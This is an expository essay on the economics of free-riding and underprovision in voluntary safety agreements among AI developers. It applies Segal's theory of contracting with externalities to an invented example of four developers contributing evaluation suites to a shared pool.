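# Free-riding and underprovision in voluntary safety agreements

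## What free-riding on a safety agreement is

In a voluntary safety agreement, companies or governments take on obligations meant to reduce some danger, and each is free to refuse. The obligations bind only the signatories, but they often reduce the danger for everyone, including non-signatories, who could have joined and did not. For example, a country outside an emissions treaty shares an atmosphere with the countries inside it. Economists call a party a free-rider if it benefits from others' contributions without contributing. Free-riding usually leads to underprovision, which means that the parties provide less safety than would maximise total surplus, the sum of all parties' benefits minus all costs. Payments between parties cancel out of that sum.

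The same problem arises among AI developers, the companies that train large AI models. They run safety evaluations, which test their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An evaluation suite is a collection of these tests with instructions for running and scoring them. The developer that builds a suite pays for the work, but rivals that obtain it can run it on their own models for much less.

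### Which safety work helps rivals

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can, at reasonable cost, keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives a low risk of world-scale war as an example. It contrasts public goods with club goods such as academic journals, which any number of people can read but a publisher can withhold from those who do not pay.

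Running an evaluation suite on one model does not stop anyone from running it on another, and Blomquist and colleagues count evaluation tools and testing frameworks among the things that developers can share widely without loss of value. But the owner can exclude others by keeping the suite private, so it becomes a public good only when the owner publishes it or puts it into an open pool. Knowledge of failures works the same way. A developer that finds a way around its own safeguards has probably learned something about its rivals' safeguards too, and can choose whether to tell them.

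A developer that prevents an accident cannot withhold the benefit from its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a bad accident may bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry. Preventing one therefore helps rivals, but the developer cannot charge them for it. Economists call such a side effect on other parties an externality, which is positive if it helps them and negative if it harms them. Companies tend to spend too little on creating positive externalities because they pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit.

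Other parts of the work stay with the company that pays for them. Skilled staff and computing power are rival and excludable. Patents and trade secrets can keep competitors from using a technique, at least for a while. A reputation for safe products also belongs to one company. Askell and colleagues accept that a company can recover its safety spending through such a reputation if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, but they doubt that most buyers of AI systems can.

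*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also distinguishes private from shared benefits, in a theoretical model where one supplier of a language model sells access to several competing firms. The supplier's safety training improves the model for all the firms, while a firm's own extra training improves only its own version. Competition generally drives the firms to spend more on their own training than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full gain from its work. These results are only suggestive about rivals who share tests, because the supplier does not compete with the firms and Tsoy models everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

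Besides taking engineering work, sharing an evaluation suite may help a rival build a better product if the suite needs sophisticated AI reasoning. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols among the safety work that developers can separate from work on making models more capable, but they list evaluation frameworks that need such reasoning among the work that developers can't separate.

### Four developers and one pool

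An example with invented numbers shows the incentives precisely. Four developers can each contribute one evaluation suite to an open pool, at a cost of 11. The cost covers the engineers' time, the work of making the tests usable by outsiders, and any competitive advantage the developer gives away. A pool of one suite is worth 10 to each developer, including those that didn't contribute. Two suites are worth 16, three are worth 20 and four are worth 22, so each adds less than the one before, as it would if the tests overlapped. A fifth party, the coordinator, might be a government institute or an industry body. It gains 6 from each suite in the pool and can make offers to the developers.

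| Suites in the pool | Payoff of a developer that contributed | Payoff of a developer that did not | Coordinator's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | 6 | 35 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 12 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 18 | 65 |
| 4 | 11 | – | 24 | 68 |

Without an agreement, a developer gains 10 from contributing its suite if no other developer contributes. If one other does, adding its own suite raises the value of the pool from 10 to 16, a gain of 6. The gain is 4 with two other contributors and 2 with three. The suite always costs 11, which is more than any of these gains, so no developer contributes and each gets 0. If all four contributed, each would get 11 after subtracting the cost.

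For the group as a whole, by contrast, each of the four suites is worth more than the 11 it costs. The first yields 46 (10 for each of the four developers and 6 for the coordinator), the second 30, the third 22 and the fourth 14. The efficient outcome is therefore four suites, with a total surplus of 68.

The fourth suite is barely worth its cost. The developers together gain 8 from it, which is less than it costs, so they would do best to stop at three if the coordinator's gain of 6 did not count. An agreement that secures three suites captures 65 of the possible 68, and one that secures two captures 54, so the size of the shortfall matters much more than whether there is one.

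This structure is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, but all do worse if everyone holds back than if all contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three broader conditions that tend to produce free-rider problems. Each party's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a party probably loses more than it gains by contributing, and one party's choice has little effect on the others' choices. The example meets all three. Strictly speaking, nobody in it is free-riding yet, because nobody has contributed to the pool. The encyclopedia calls this the "non-production" form of the free-rider problem.

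The example simplifies in two ways. First, the surplus of 68 counts only the five parties, so it omits the people an unsafe model might hurt, unless the coordinator's gain stands in for the public's. Second, the example assumes that contributions add up. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety problems depend on the weakest link, where one careless developer can endanger everyone, and that others need a single breakthrough that everyone can then use. Three suites out of four would be a poor result for a weakest-link problem, while one would be enough for a breakthrough problem.

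### From Hume's meadow to private provision

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that a common interest does not by itself lead a group to act on it, and that the difficulty grows with the size of the group. His remedy was to attach private benefits to taking part, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics says collective action can eventually become possible if either the group is small enough or there are "selective incentives" of the kind Olson described.

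The four developers in the example fail to build a suite, even though the group is small, because a lone contributor keeps only 10 of the 46 that its suite produces, which is less than the 11 it costs to build. If one developer valued the first suite at 12, it would build that suite by itself and the other three would use it without contributing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Its members still fall well short of the efficient outcome, because a second suite would be worth only about 6 to any of them.

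Economists' standard account of voluntary contributions comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In the model, each party chooses its own contribution, taking the others' contributions as given. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that under very weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, a set of contributions from which no party gains by departing alone. Some of the model's implications surprised their colleagues, as Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) recall in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*. For instance, if a government taxes the contributors to supply the good itself, they cut their own contributions by the full amount of the tax.

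The four-developer example shows a cruder version of this crowding out. Suppose one developer values the first suite at 12, and a public body then adds a suite to the pool at the developers' expense. That developer now has no reason to build, because its suite would be the second, which is worth less to it than the building cost of 11. The pool ends up with one suite, as it would have without the public body.

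### What a party gets by refusing

An agreement is supposed to prevent free-riding by binding each developer to contribute. But developers have to sign it first, and each will compare what it would get by signing with what it would get by staying out. The payoff from staying out, given what the others do, is the developer's reservation payoff. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) builds a general theory of contracts around this payoff, with public goods as one application.

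The phrase "given what the others do" matters because refusing becomes more attractive as more developers sign. A developer that refuses gets 0 if no other developer has signed and contributes, 10 if one has, 16 if two have, and 20 if three have. A developer that expects to be the only signatory would get −1 from contributing, so a payment of 1 would be enough to make it willing. A developer that expects the other three to sign would get 11 by joining them or 20 by staying out, so it would want a payment of at least 9.

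When some parties sign an agreement, their signing affects those that have not signed. Economists call this an externality on non-signatories. Signatories also benefit when others sign, which is an externality on signatories. For example, a contributor's payoff rises from −1 when it contributes alone to 11 when three others also contribute. The two externalities occur together in an open pool, so they are easy to confuse.

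If the pool is closed, so that only contributors may use the tests, a developer that refuses to join gets 0 however many others have signed, while a contributor's payoff still rises with each new member. A developer then gains by joining as soon as one other does, since 16 minus 11 leaves 5. The developers might still all stay out if each expects the others to. But none can do better than the 11 it would get in a full pool, so their interests no longer conflict, and they lack only assurance about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a coordination problem, which is different from free-riding and usually milder.

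However, members can exclude outsiders from only some of an agreement's benefits. A developer can withhold its tests and its reports of failures, but outsiders still benefit when serious accidents are prevented. The more an agreement's value lies in preventing disasters that would damage everyone, the less its members can deter refusal by keeping their work to themselves.

### Three things that can be secret

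At least three different things in a safety agreement may be secret, and any of them can be secret while the others are public. People often overlook this when they call an agreement "confidential".

A coordinator may keep the terms it offers each developer secret from the others. Each developer then knows its own terms but has to guess its rivals' terms. The guess matters because its reservation payoff depends on whether they will sign. Secrecy also lets the coordinator change one developer's terms without the others noticing, which it may be tempted to do. Segal found that public and private offers lead to inefficient outcomes for different reasons.

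Members may keep what they share secret from outsiders. They might exchange full test suites among themselves and publish only a summary, or nothing. Secrecy can reduce free-riding, since it stops outsiders from using what members share. It may also protect the tests, because if the questions reach a model's training data, evaluators can no longer learn much about the model from a good score. But outsiders then run weaker tests on their own models, and everyone is exposed to the accidents that follow. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure as a compromise, with the general methods open and the sensitive technical details withheld.

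What each party does may be secret too, even when the text of the agreement is public. Outsiders, and often the other members, cannot easily tell whether a developer contributed its best tests or some it had already discarded. Blomquist and colleagues treat verification as an unsolved problem and warn of "safety-washing", in which an organisation describes capability advances as safety work. A signatory can therefore free-ride. Suppose three developers contribute sound test suites, and the fourth signs, accepts a payment of 9 for doing so, and hands over an empty suite that cost it nothing. It ends up with 29, compared with 20 if it had openly refused to sign.

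## When a coordinator publishes its offers

Segal's model has one coordinator and any number of other parties. In its simplest version, the coordinator makes each party a take-it-or-leave-it offer, publishes all the offers and cannot go back on them. The parties then simultaneously accept or refuse. No offer depends on how many others accept, though a coordinator that could add such a condition would do much better.

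### The coordinator's profit

An offer to party i has two parts. The first is a trade, xᵢ, which in the evaluation example is the number of suites the party contributes, 0 or 1. The second is a payment, tᵢ, from the party to the coordinator. It is negative when the coordinator pays the party. If x is the list of everyone's trades, the party's payoff is

uᵢ(x) − tᵢ

and the coordinator's is

f(x) + Σtᵢ

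where f(x) is what the coordinator gains from the trades before any payments. The externalities are in uᵢ, because it depends on the whole list x and not just on the party's own trade.

A party accepts if signing leaves it at least as well off as refusing would, given that the others accept. Economists call this the participation constraint:

uᵢ(x) − tᵢ ≥ uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the party's reservation payoff, with its own trade set to 0 and the others' trades, x₋ᵢ, unchanged. A coordinator that wants profit will leave no gap between the two sides, since with a gap it could charge more, or pay less, and still get the signature. Each payment is then tᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ). Putting these payments into the coordinator's payoff gives

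f(x) + Σuᵢ(x) − Σuᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ)

The first two terms add up to total surplus, so the coordinator maximises total surplus minus the sum of the reservation payoffs. If that sum were fixed, the coordinator would choose what is best for the group. But when non-signatories benefit from others' signing, each new signatory makes refusing more attractive. The coordinator then has to pay signatories more, so it can make more money by keeping the agreement small.

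### Why the coordinator stops at one suite

In the four-developer example, the coordinator can buy one suite for 1, but each further suite raises the payment that every contributor needs.

| Suites bought | Payment to each contributor | Total surplus | Sum of reservation payoffs | Coordinator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 54 | 52 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 65 | 68 | −3 |
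| 4 | 9 | 68 | 80 | −12 |

The sum of reservation payoffs includes the payoffs of developers that get no offer. For example, when the coordinator buys one suite, the contributor would have got 0 by refusing and the other three get 10 each, so the sum is 30.

The coordinator gains 6 from every suite, but it doesn't buy the second, which costs only 5, because doing so would also raise the price of the first from 1 to 5. The second suite would therefore add 9 to the coordinator's bill. The third would add 11 and the fourth 15. A large employer faces the same problem when it can't hire one more worker without raising everyone's wage.

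The coordinator stops at one suite, which gives a total surplus of 35 out of a possible 68, compared with 0 without any agreement. Most of the surplus goes to the three developers that got no offer. They end up with 10 each, while the contributor ends up with 0 and the coordinator with 5, so every developer would rather be one of those three.

### Segal's two propositions

In Proposition 1, Segal shows that the coordinator chooses an efficient outcome when no party's reservation payoff depends on what the others trade. Signatories may still affect one another, but the coordinator can account for those effects in the prices because it has publicly committed to everyone's terms.

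Proposition 2 covers the cases where signing affects non-signatories, and it needs two conditions. Condition W is that total surplus depends only on the total amount traded, regardless of who trades it. Condition D is that everyone trades in the same increments, such as whole suites. When both hold, the total amount traded is no higher than the efficient amount if non-signatories benefit from others' signing, and no lower if they are harmed by it.

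To outline the proof for the beneficial case, suppose the coordinator plans a total above the efficient one. Cutting it to the efficient total would not lower total surplus, by definition. It would not raise the reservation payoffs either, because anyone who refused would have less to free-ride on. The coordinator's profit is total surplus minus the reservation payoffs, so the cut can't reduce it.

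Condition D guarantees that the coordinator can cut the total without increasing anyone's trade. In Segal's example of how this can fail, one party can trade only in multiples of 3 and another only in multiples of 5. The second party can supply a total of 10 alone. To reduce the total to 8, the coordinator needs 3 units from the first party and 5 from the second. The first party's trade rises from 0 to 3, which raises the second party's reservation payoff.

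The evaluation example meets both conditions, because the developers are identical and each contributes one suite or none. Real developers would probably fail Condition W, since one company's tests may be cheaper to build than another's, or cover a danger that matters more.

Segal's Example 1 shows that the distortion can change direction without Condition W. Two parties each choose how much to trade, and each benefits from the other's trade even if it refuses its own offer. With his numbers, the efficient trades are 30 elevenths of a unit for the first party and 21 for the second. The coordinator chooses 37 and 16, so the total rises from 51 to 53 even though non-signatories benefit. The coordinator cuts the second party's trade because that trade greatly raises the first party's reservation payoff. The two trades partly substitute for each other, so the cut makes the first party's trade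 more valuable. The first party can also expand cheaply, and its increase is larger than the cut.

A coordinator that buys safety tests could make the same mistake, buying too few of the tests that help everyone and too many of the others. Counting the test suites in the pool would not reveal the problem.

Even when both conditions hold, Proposition 2 gives only the direction of any inefficiency, and Segal points out that it doesn't rule out an efficient outcome. The size of the shortfall depends on the numbers. In the evaluation example, it is nearly half of the possible surplus.

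### Closing the pool

Proposition 1 suggests a remedy, which is to stop non-signatories from benefiting. In Segal's application to public goods, a provider that can exclude non-contributors will supply the efficient amount, even though contributors still benefit from one another.

In the example, suppose that only contributors may use the pool and that outsiders get no indirect benefit from it. Each developer then gets 11 in a full pool and 0 if it refuses to join, so the coordinator can charge each one 11 to join instead of paying it 9. The coordinator collects 44 in charges and gains 24 from the suites, for the whole surplus of 68. It would get only 45 if it stopped at three suites.

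The developers, however, end up with nothing. In the open pool with one suite, three of them got 10 each. Unless the coordinator shared some of its gain with them, they would have good reason to oppose the closed pool, even though it produces almost twice the surplus.

A coordinator can keep all four test suites in the pool even if exclusion is incomplete. Suppose an outsider still gets half of the pool's value, because other developers' tests prevent accidents that would have hurt it too. If the other three sign, a developer gets 10 by refusing and 11 by contributing, so the coordinator can still charge each of the four developers 1. Its profit is then 28, more than it would make with a smaller pool. With these invented numbers, the coordinator keeps all four suites until outsiders get about 72% of what members get, and then starts to shrink the pool.

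### When signing hurts those who stay out

When an agreement harms non-signatories, the coordinator may sign up too many parties. Suppose a coordinator sells the four developers a safety certificate that proves nothing about their models. Holding it costs a developer 4 in paperwork. But customers grow wary of developers without one, so those developers each lose 3 for every developer that has one.

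The efficient number of certificates is zero, because they produce only costs. But a developer that expects the other three to hold certificates will lose 9 without one and only 4 in paperwork with one, so it is willing to pay up to 5. The coordinator can sell all four at that price and make 20. Each developer loses 9, and total surplus is −16.

In a 1997 draft of his paper, Segal proved that when non-signatories are harmed, a ban on contracting would leave every party at least as well off. Here a ban would raise each developer's payoff from −9 to 0. In the open evaluation pool, where non-signatories benefit, a ban would lower the payoffs of three developers by 10 each. An assessment of whether a safety accord helps or hurts its industry could therefore start with how it affects the companies outside it. Critics who say that accords favour incumbents are making a claim about that effect.

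The coordinator's profit of 20 depends on developers expecting each other to buy. If a developer expects nobody else to buy, buying at 5 costs it 9 in all, while staying out costs it nothing. Everyone refusing is therefore also an equilibrium, and every developer prefers it. As Chan (2025) notes in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, the 1999 model assumes the equilibrium that is best for the coordinator. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003), Segal asked what happens if the coordinator can't count on that equilibrium.

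The coordinator can still sell the certificates, but it has to win the developers over one by one. It pays the first developer 4, which covers the paperwork, so that developer accepts even if nobody else does. The second knows the first will hold a certificate and would lose 3 by refusing, so a payment of 1 covers the rest of its paperwork. The third would lose 6 by refusing, so it will pay 2, and the fourth would lose 9, so it will pay 5. Economists call this divide and conquer. All four developers still end up with certificates, but the coordinator's profit falls from 20 to 2.

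If the paperwork cost 5 instead of 4, the outcome would depend on what developers expected each other to do. The coordinator would lose 2 by dividing and conquering, so it would sell nothing to developers who expected others to refuse. If they expected everyone to buy, it could still sell all four certificates at 4 each. Segal reports a similar pattern for exclusive-dealing contracts, in which an established seller pays buyers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. Buyers always sign inefficient contracts if the seller can steer their expectations, but only sometimes if they coordinate among themselves.

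Expectations matter here because each developer becomes keener to buy as others do. Halac (2024), in the lecture *Contracting for Coordination*, shows that the cheapest offers that are sure to work then treat even identical parties differently, as the four certificate prices do. When the parties aren't identical, Chan finds in a broad class of models that the coordinator should start with those that care least about what the others do. It would give its best terms to developers with little to lose from being uncertified and charge the most to those with a lot to lose. Both results assume that everyone can see the terms. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that offers of this kind can't arise in equilibrium when they are confidential and the parties hold passive beliefs. Under passive beliefs, an unexpected offer doesn't change what a party believes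 about the others' offers.

In the open evaluation pool, a developer is less willing to contribute when others contribute more, and Halac shows that pessimistic expectations make no difference in such cases. A developer that accepts an offer of 9 when it expects three other suites would accept it even more readily if it expected fewer. The underprovision result is therefore more robust than the result that certificates are oversold.

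The closed pool is more like the certificate, since nobody wants to pay 11 to join an empty pool. To be sure of getting all four suites, the coordinator would have to pay the first developer 1 and charge the others 5, 9 and 11. Its profit would be 48 instead of 68, and the developers would keep the other 20 of the surplus. The coordinator would still want all four suites, so the outcome would remain efficient.

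### Who could make the offers to AI developers

The coordinator in the model has money, knows what each developer would accept, can commit to published terms and can tell a sound suite from an empty one. A government institute could come close to this, but it would not normally seek a profit, which changes the result a great deal. If it only had to break even, it could buy two suites and bring total surplus to 54. If it wanted the largest total surplus and had a budget to cover losses, it would buy all four and lose 12.

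Raising public money also has a cost, because taxes discourage some useful activity. Suppose each unit the institute pays out costs the economy a further 0.3. The fourth suite adds 3 to total surplus but 15 to the payments, and raising that 15 costs the economy 4.5, so the institute would do best to stop at three suites. That would still bring a surplus of 65 before the cost of the taxes. The worst underprovision in the example therefore occurs when the coordinator keeps what it doesn't spend. For a public body, a small budget or poor information about developers' costs may be a bigger obstacle, since every developer has a reason to exaggerate what a suite would cost it.

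The developers could instead set up an industry body and fund it themselves. A subscription of 3 from each would cover the loss of 12 on four suites and leave every developer with 17. But the subscriptions have the same free-rider problem as the suites, because a developer that stayed out of the body would get 20 if the other three still contributed.

A third candidate is a company that rents out computing power to several developers. It would probably want a profit, so Segal's calculation suits the company better than it suits a government. Developers also need its computing power, which it could offer as a reward or threaten to withhold.

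Paying in computing power doesn't quite fit the model, where a payment only moves value from one party to another. Extra computing power for one developer may harm its competitors, and everyone else too if the developer uses it to build a dangerous model sooner. Segal met the same difficulty with companies in financial distress. He notes that his model can't capture a creditor forgiving some of a company's debt in exchange for cash, because the forgiveness helps the other creditors while the cash payment harms them.

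Access to information may work better as payment, because it costs little to give. Suppose a briefing on security threats costs a government almost nothing to give signatories and is worth a little more than 9 to each developer. All four would contribute their suites in return for it, and the government would keep its whole gain of 24. The briefing is one of Olson's selective incentives, so it works only if the government withholds it from non-signatories, whose models may then be less safe.

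The coordinator may also be unable to make an offer to one of the developers, perhaps because that developer is in a rival country. This would change nothing in the open pool, since the coordinator wants only one suite anyway. In the closed pool it would cut the surplus from 68 to 45. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, studies contracts with an insider whose best choice depends on what an outsider who can't be offered a contract does, and finds that publishing the contract can leave the coordinator worse off than keeping it private.

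### If the developers make the offers

A few large AI companies might make their own offers to the coordinator instead of waiting for a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities* (Segal and Whinston, 2003) calls the usual arrangement, in which the coordinator makes the offers, the "offer game". It calls the arrangement in which the other parties make simultaneous offers to the coordinator the "bidding game".

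In the evaluation example, the bidding game produces two suites and a total surplus of 54, compared with 35 when the coordinator makes the offers. The coordinator gains 6 from each suite, so a developer can ask for 6. The developer also gains 10 from its own suite if no other developer contributes, or 6 if one other does. Either amount, added to the coordinator's 6, covers the cost of 11. A third developer would gain only 4 from its suite, for a total of 10, so it stays out. When the coordinator made the offers, it didn't buy a second suite because it would have had to pay more for the first. A developer bidding for itself doesn't have to consider that, but it also ignores what its suite is worth to the other developers, so the bidding stops short of four suites.

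The order of talks may also matter when the developers have bargaining power. Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations*, analyse a coordinator that negotiates with two parties in turn. They find that total surplus is highest if the coordinator negotiates with the stronger party first, whether the externalities are positive or negative.

Developers could also offer one another payments directly, without a coordinator, but that doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players make binding offers to pay each other for particular actions before the game begins. The outcome is not always efficient, even with complete information and contracts that cost nothing, and their examples include voluntary contributions to public goods. In *Contracting with externalities and outside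 options*, Bloch and Gomes let players form coalitions over time. As long as coordination doesn't fail, outcomes are efficient if what a player gets by staying out doesn't depend on what the others do, and may be inefficient if it does. This is close to what Proposition 1 suggests, although their model has no coordinator who could profit from keeping the agreement small.

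## When each developer sees only its own offer

When the coordinator published its offers, it bought only one suite because buying a second would have raised the price of the first from 1 to 5. The first contributor could have asked for the higher price because it would have seen the second offer. If offers are confidential, the first contributor doesn't know about the second offer, and its price stays at 1. The coordinator can also no longer credibly promise one developer what it will offer the others, and this changes how many suites it buys.

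Only the terms are secret here. The suites still go into an open pool, so every developer learns how many others contributed, but only after it has signed. A coordinator can also lose the power to commit without secrecy. Segal mentions a model in which a seller approaches one group of buyers now and another later, and can't promise the first group what it will charge the second. A coordinator that publishes every contract but stays free to sign new ones next month has the same problem.

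### A supplier that oversells

Much of the research on confidential offers concerns companies that supply competing firms. *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) describes how each firm fears that the supplier will hurt it by renegotiating a rival's contract.

Segal's Example 2 shows why the fear is reasonable. A supplier with no costs sells an input to two firms, which use it to make the same product. The product's price is 1 − X, where X is the total quantity the firms sell. The combined profit of the supplier and the firms is highest, at 1/4, when X is 1/2. With published contracts, the supplier can achieve this by selling each firm 1/4. The product then sells for 1/2 and each firm earns 1/8, all of which the supplier charges for the input.

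Now suppose the first firm has signed its contract and the supplier talks to the second in private. Given that the first firm will sell 1/4, the second earns the most by selling 3/8. The price falls to 3/8, and the second firm's revenue rises from 8/64 to 9/64, all of which the supplier can collect, for a gain of 1/64. The first firm's revenue falls from 8/64 to 6/64, but it has already agreed to pay 8/64 for its supplies, so it loses 2/64.

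A firm that foresees this won't agree to pay 1/8. Instead, each firm buys 1/3, the quantity at which no side deal is worth making. Joint profit is then 2/9 instead of 1/4, and since the supplier collects all of it, the supplier bears the whole loss from its own freedom to cheat. With ten firms, the total quantity would be 10/11 and the price would be close to zero, as if many suppliers were competing. Consumers gain from the lower price, but Segal's measure of efficiency excludes them because they aren't parties to the contracts.

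### Segal's equilibrium condition

Whether a developer accepts its offer now depends on what it believes about the offers it can't see. In equilibrium, a developer that receives the offer it expected is also right about the others' offers. If it receives a different offer, we need an assumption about what it then believes. Under passive beliefs, its expectations about the others' offers don't change. Segal takes this assumption from research on supply contracts, because without some restriction on beliefs the game has an enormous number of equilibria.

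Let x̂ be the list of trades that everyone expects. Party i accepts a trade xᵢ with a payment tᵢ if

uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ) − tᵢ ≥ uᵢ(0, x̂₋ᵢ)

This looks like the participation constraint for published offers, but the right-hand side is now a fixed number. Whatever the coordinator secretly does with the other parties, party i's reservation payoff stays where its expectations put it. The coordinator can therefore ignore the reservation payoffs when it chooses the trades. The expected trades x̂ form an equilibrium only if, among all possible lists x, they maximise

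f(x) + Σuᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ)

The reservation payoffs, which gave the coordinator its reason to keep the agreement small, no longer appear in the expression. But the expression still isn't total surplus, because it values each party's trade as if the others were still doing what that party expects. The coordinator therefore ignores how an extra trade helps or harms parties that have already signed.

The coordinator can't make a higher profit by keeping its offers confidential, because it could publicly offer any trades it can bring about in confidence, at the same payments. Segal compares the coordinator to a player who would rather move first than at the same time as everyone else.

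### Buying a second suite quietly

In the four-developer example, suppose everyone expects the coordinator to buy one suite for 1, as it does when it publishes its offers. The coordinator makes a confidential offer to a second developer. That developer expects one suite regardless of its choice, so it would get 10 by refusing and 5 by contributing (16 minus the cost of 11). It therefore accepts if the coordinator pays it at least 5. This second suite is worth 6 to the coordinator, and the first contributor still gets only 1 because it doesn't know about the deal. The coordinator's profit rises from 5 to 6, so buying one suite is no longer an equilibrium.

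The developers can work this out too. A developer that expects a second suite will accept no less than 5, so the coordinator pays 5 for each of the two and makes 2. It then has no profitable secret deal left. A third developer would want 7 for a suite worth 6 to the coordinator, and dropping one of the two contributors would save 5 but lose a suite worth 6. With any other number of suites, the coordinator would have a profitable secret deal, so two is the only equilibrium.

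Total surplus rises from 35 to 54. The two contributors end up with 10 each and the other two developers with 16 each, so no developer does worse than with published offers, but the coordinator's profit falls from 5 to 2. The coordinator would like to promise to stop at one suite, but if the developers believed the promise, it could make 1 more by breaking it.

The secret purchase here helps the existing contributor, whose pool grows, whereas the supplier's side deal in Example 2 hurt the firm that had already signed. The coordinator can't charge for that help, so it still stops short of four suites. A third suite would bring the other three developers a total of 12, but they aren't part of the deal. The bidding game stops at two suites for the same reason, though the coordinator then keeps nothing.

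The gain from secrecy disappears if secrecy drives the coordinator away. Suppose the coordinator had to spend 3 on staff before making any offers. It would still make 2 with published offers, so it would go ahead, but with confidential offers it would lose 1, so it wouldn't start and there would be no pool. Segal gives a similar warning about company takeovers, drawing on simulations by Harrington and Prokop. A bidder that can't commit to its offer is more likely to succeed, but it earns less and may not recover the cost of preparing the bid.

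The public institute that counts a cost of 0.3 for each unit it pays out could also be worse off with confidential offers. With published offers, it buys three suites, and the surplus after the cost of the taxes is 58.7. With confidential offers, it would be tempted to buy the fourth suite, because paying that developer the 9 it wants would cost only 2.7 in lost activity, less than the 3 that the suite adds. But once the developers expect four suites, all of them want 9, and the surplus after taxes falls to 57.2.

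A coordinator could make its promise credible with a clause that gives every contributor the highest payment any of them receives. The second suite would then cost the coordinator 9 again, so it would stop at one suite. McAfee and Schwartz found that nondiscrimination clauses generally can't curb a supplier's opportunism, but supply contracts have more terms to vary than a contract that sets one payment for one suite. In the evaluation example, the clause would work, but it would reduce the group's surplus by 19.

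### Suites that are worth more together

So far the tests have overlapped. Suppose instead that each suite covers a different route by which a model could cause the same kind of damage, so a developer learns little until it has tested most of the routes. Pools of one to four suites are now worth 2, 6, 12 and 22 to each developer. A suite still costs 11, and the coordinator still gains 6 from each suite.

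| Suites bought | Published payment to each contributor | Total surplus | Coordinator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 33 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 68 | 20 |

With published offers the coordinator can buy all four suites for 1 each, because every new contributor makes the others cheaper.

With confidential offers there are two equilibria. If each developer expects the other three to contribute, it accepts a payment of 1, and the coordinator has no reason to drop anyone. If each expects nobody else to contribute, it wants 9, but the coordinator won't pay more than 6, so it buys nothing. An agreement that includes only some of the developers can't be an equilibrium. A developer left out expects one more of the others to contribute than an included developer does, so it would accept less, and the coordinator would gain by swapping them. Segal proves in an appendix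 that this holds whenever the parties are identical and each becomes strictly more willing to sign as more of the others sign.

Publishing the offers doesn't by itself remove the need for favourable expectations. At a published payment of 1, a developer that contributed alone would get −8, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. But the coordinator can publish payments of 9, 7, 5 and 1, using the same divide-and-conquer approach as with the certificates. Each developer then needs to count only on those with higher payments to sign, so with a little extra to break ties, all four sign whatever they expected at the start. The payments total 22, which leaves the coordinator 2 of its 24, and total surplus is still 68.

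These payments don't work if the offers are confidential, because the second developer accepts 7 only if it knows that the first has been offered enough to sign. If the second, third and fourth developers don't know about the other offers and expect nobody to contribute, each of them wants 9 as well. Four payments of 9 would cost the coordinator 36 for suites worth 24 to it.

An announcement might be enough to avoid the bad equilibrium, though. If the coordinator announces that it is offering 1 to everyone and the developers believe it, the coordinator does best by making that offer. All five parties prefer the result to having no pool. But with overlapping tests, a coordinator that announces it will buy only one suite has a reason to break its word as soon as the developers believe it. Confidentiality may therefore do less damage to complementary pools than one would expect from the existence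 of a bad equilibrium, provided the parties can talk to one another.

### When secrecy raises total surplus

In Proposition 3, Segal shows that every equilibrium with confidential offers is efficient if there is an efficient outcome where no party's payoff depends on what the others trade. His leading example is a takeover by a bidder that would run a company better than its present managers. The more shares the bidder holds, the more the company is worth. With published offers, shareholders want to keep their shares and benefit from the improvement, so the bidder buys too few. In a version in Segal's 1997 draft, with no bidding costs and many shareholders, the bidder buys about half the shares and achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement. With confidential offers, it buys all the shares.

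The difference arises because a shareholder who has sold everything no longer cares how many others sell, so the bidder's secret deals can't affect that shareholder. Developers are rarely in this position, because a developer that hands over a test suite still uses the pool and so still cares how many suites are in it.

Proposition 4 covers cases where signatories affect one another at the efficient outcome. Like Proposition 2, it needs Conditions W and D. The total is then no higher than the efficient amount if signatories benefit from others' trades, as in the overlapping pool, where two suites are too few. It is no lower if others' trades harm them, as with the supplier, whose total of 2/3 is too much. With confidential offers, the direction of the error therefore depends on the externality on signatories, whereas with published offers it depended on the externality on non-signatories.

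Secrecy makes no difference if the two externalities are equal (Segal's Proposition 5). Suppose the four suites test for unrelated dangers, and each is worth 4 to every developer regardless of what else is in the pool. Each developer then requires a payment of 7 to contribute, whatever it knows or believes about the others. The coordinator gains only 6 from a suite, so it buys none, whether its offers are public or secret. Each suite would have produced total benefits of 22 at a cost of 11, so both arrangements can lead to the same inefficient outcome.

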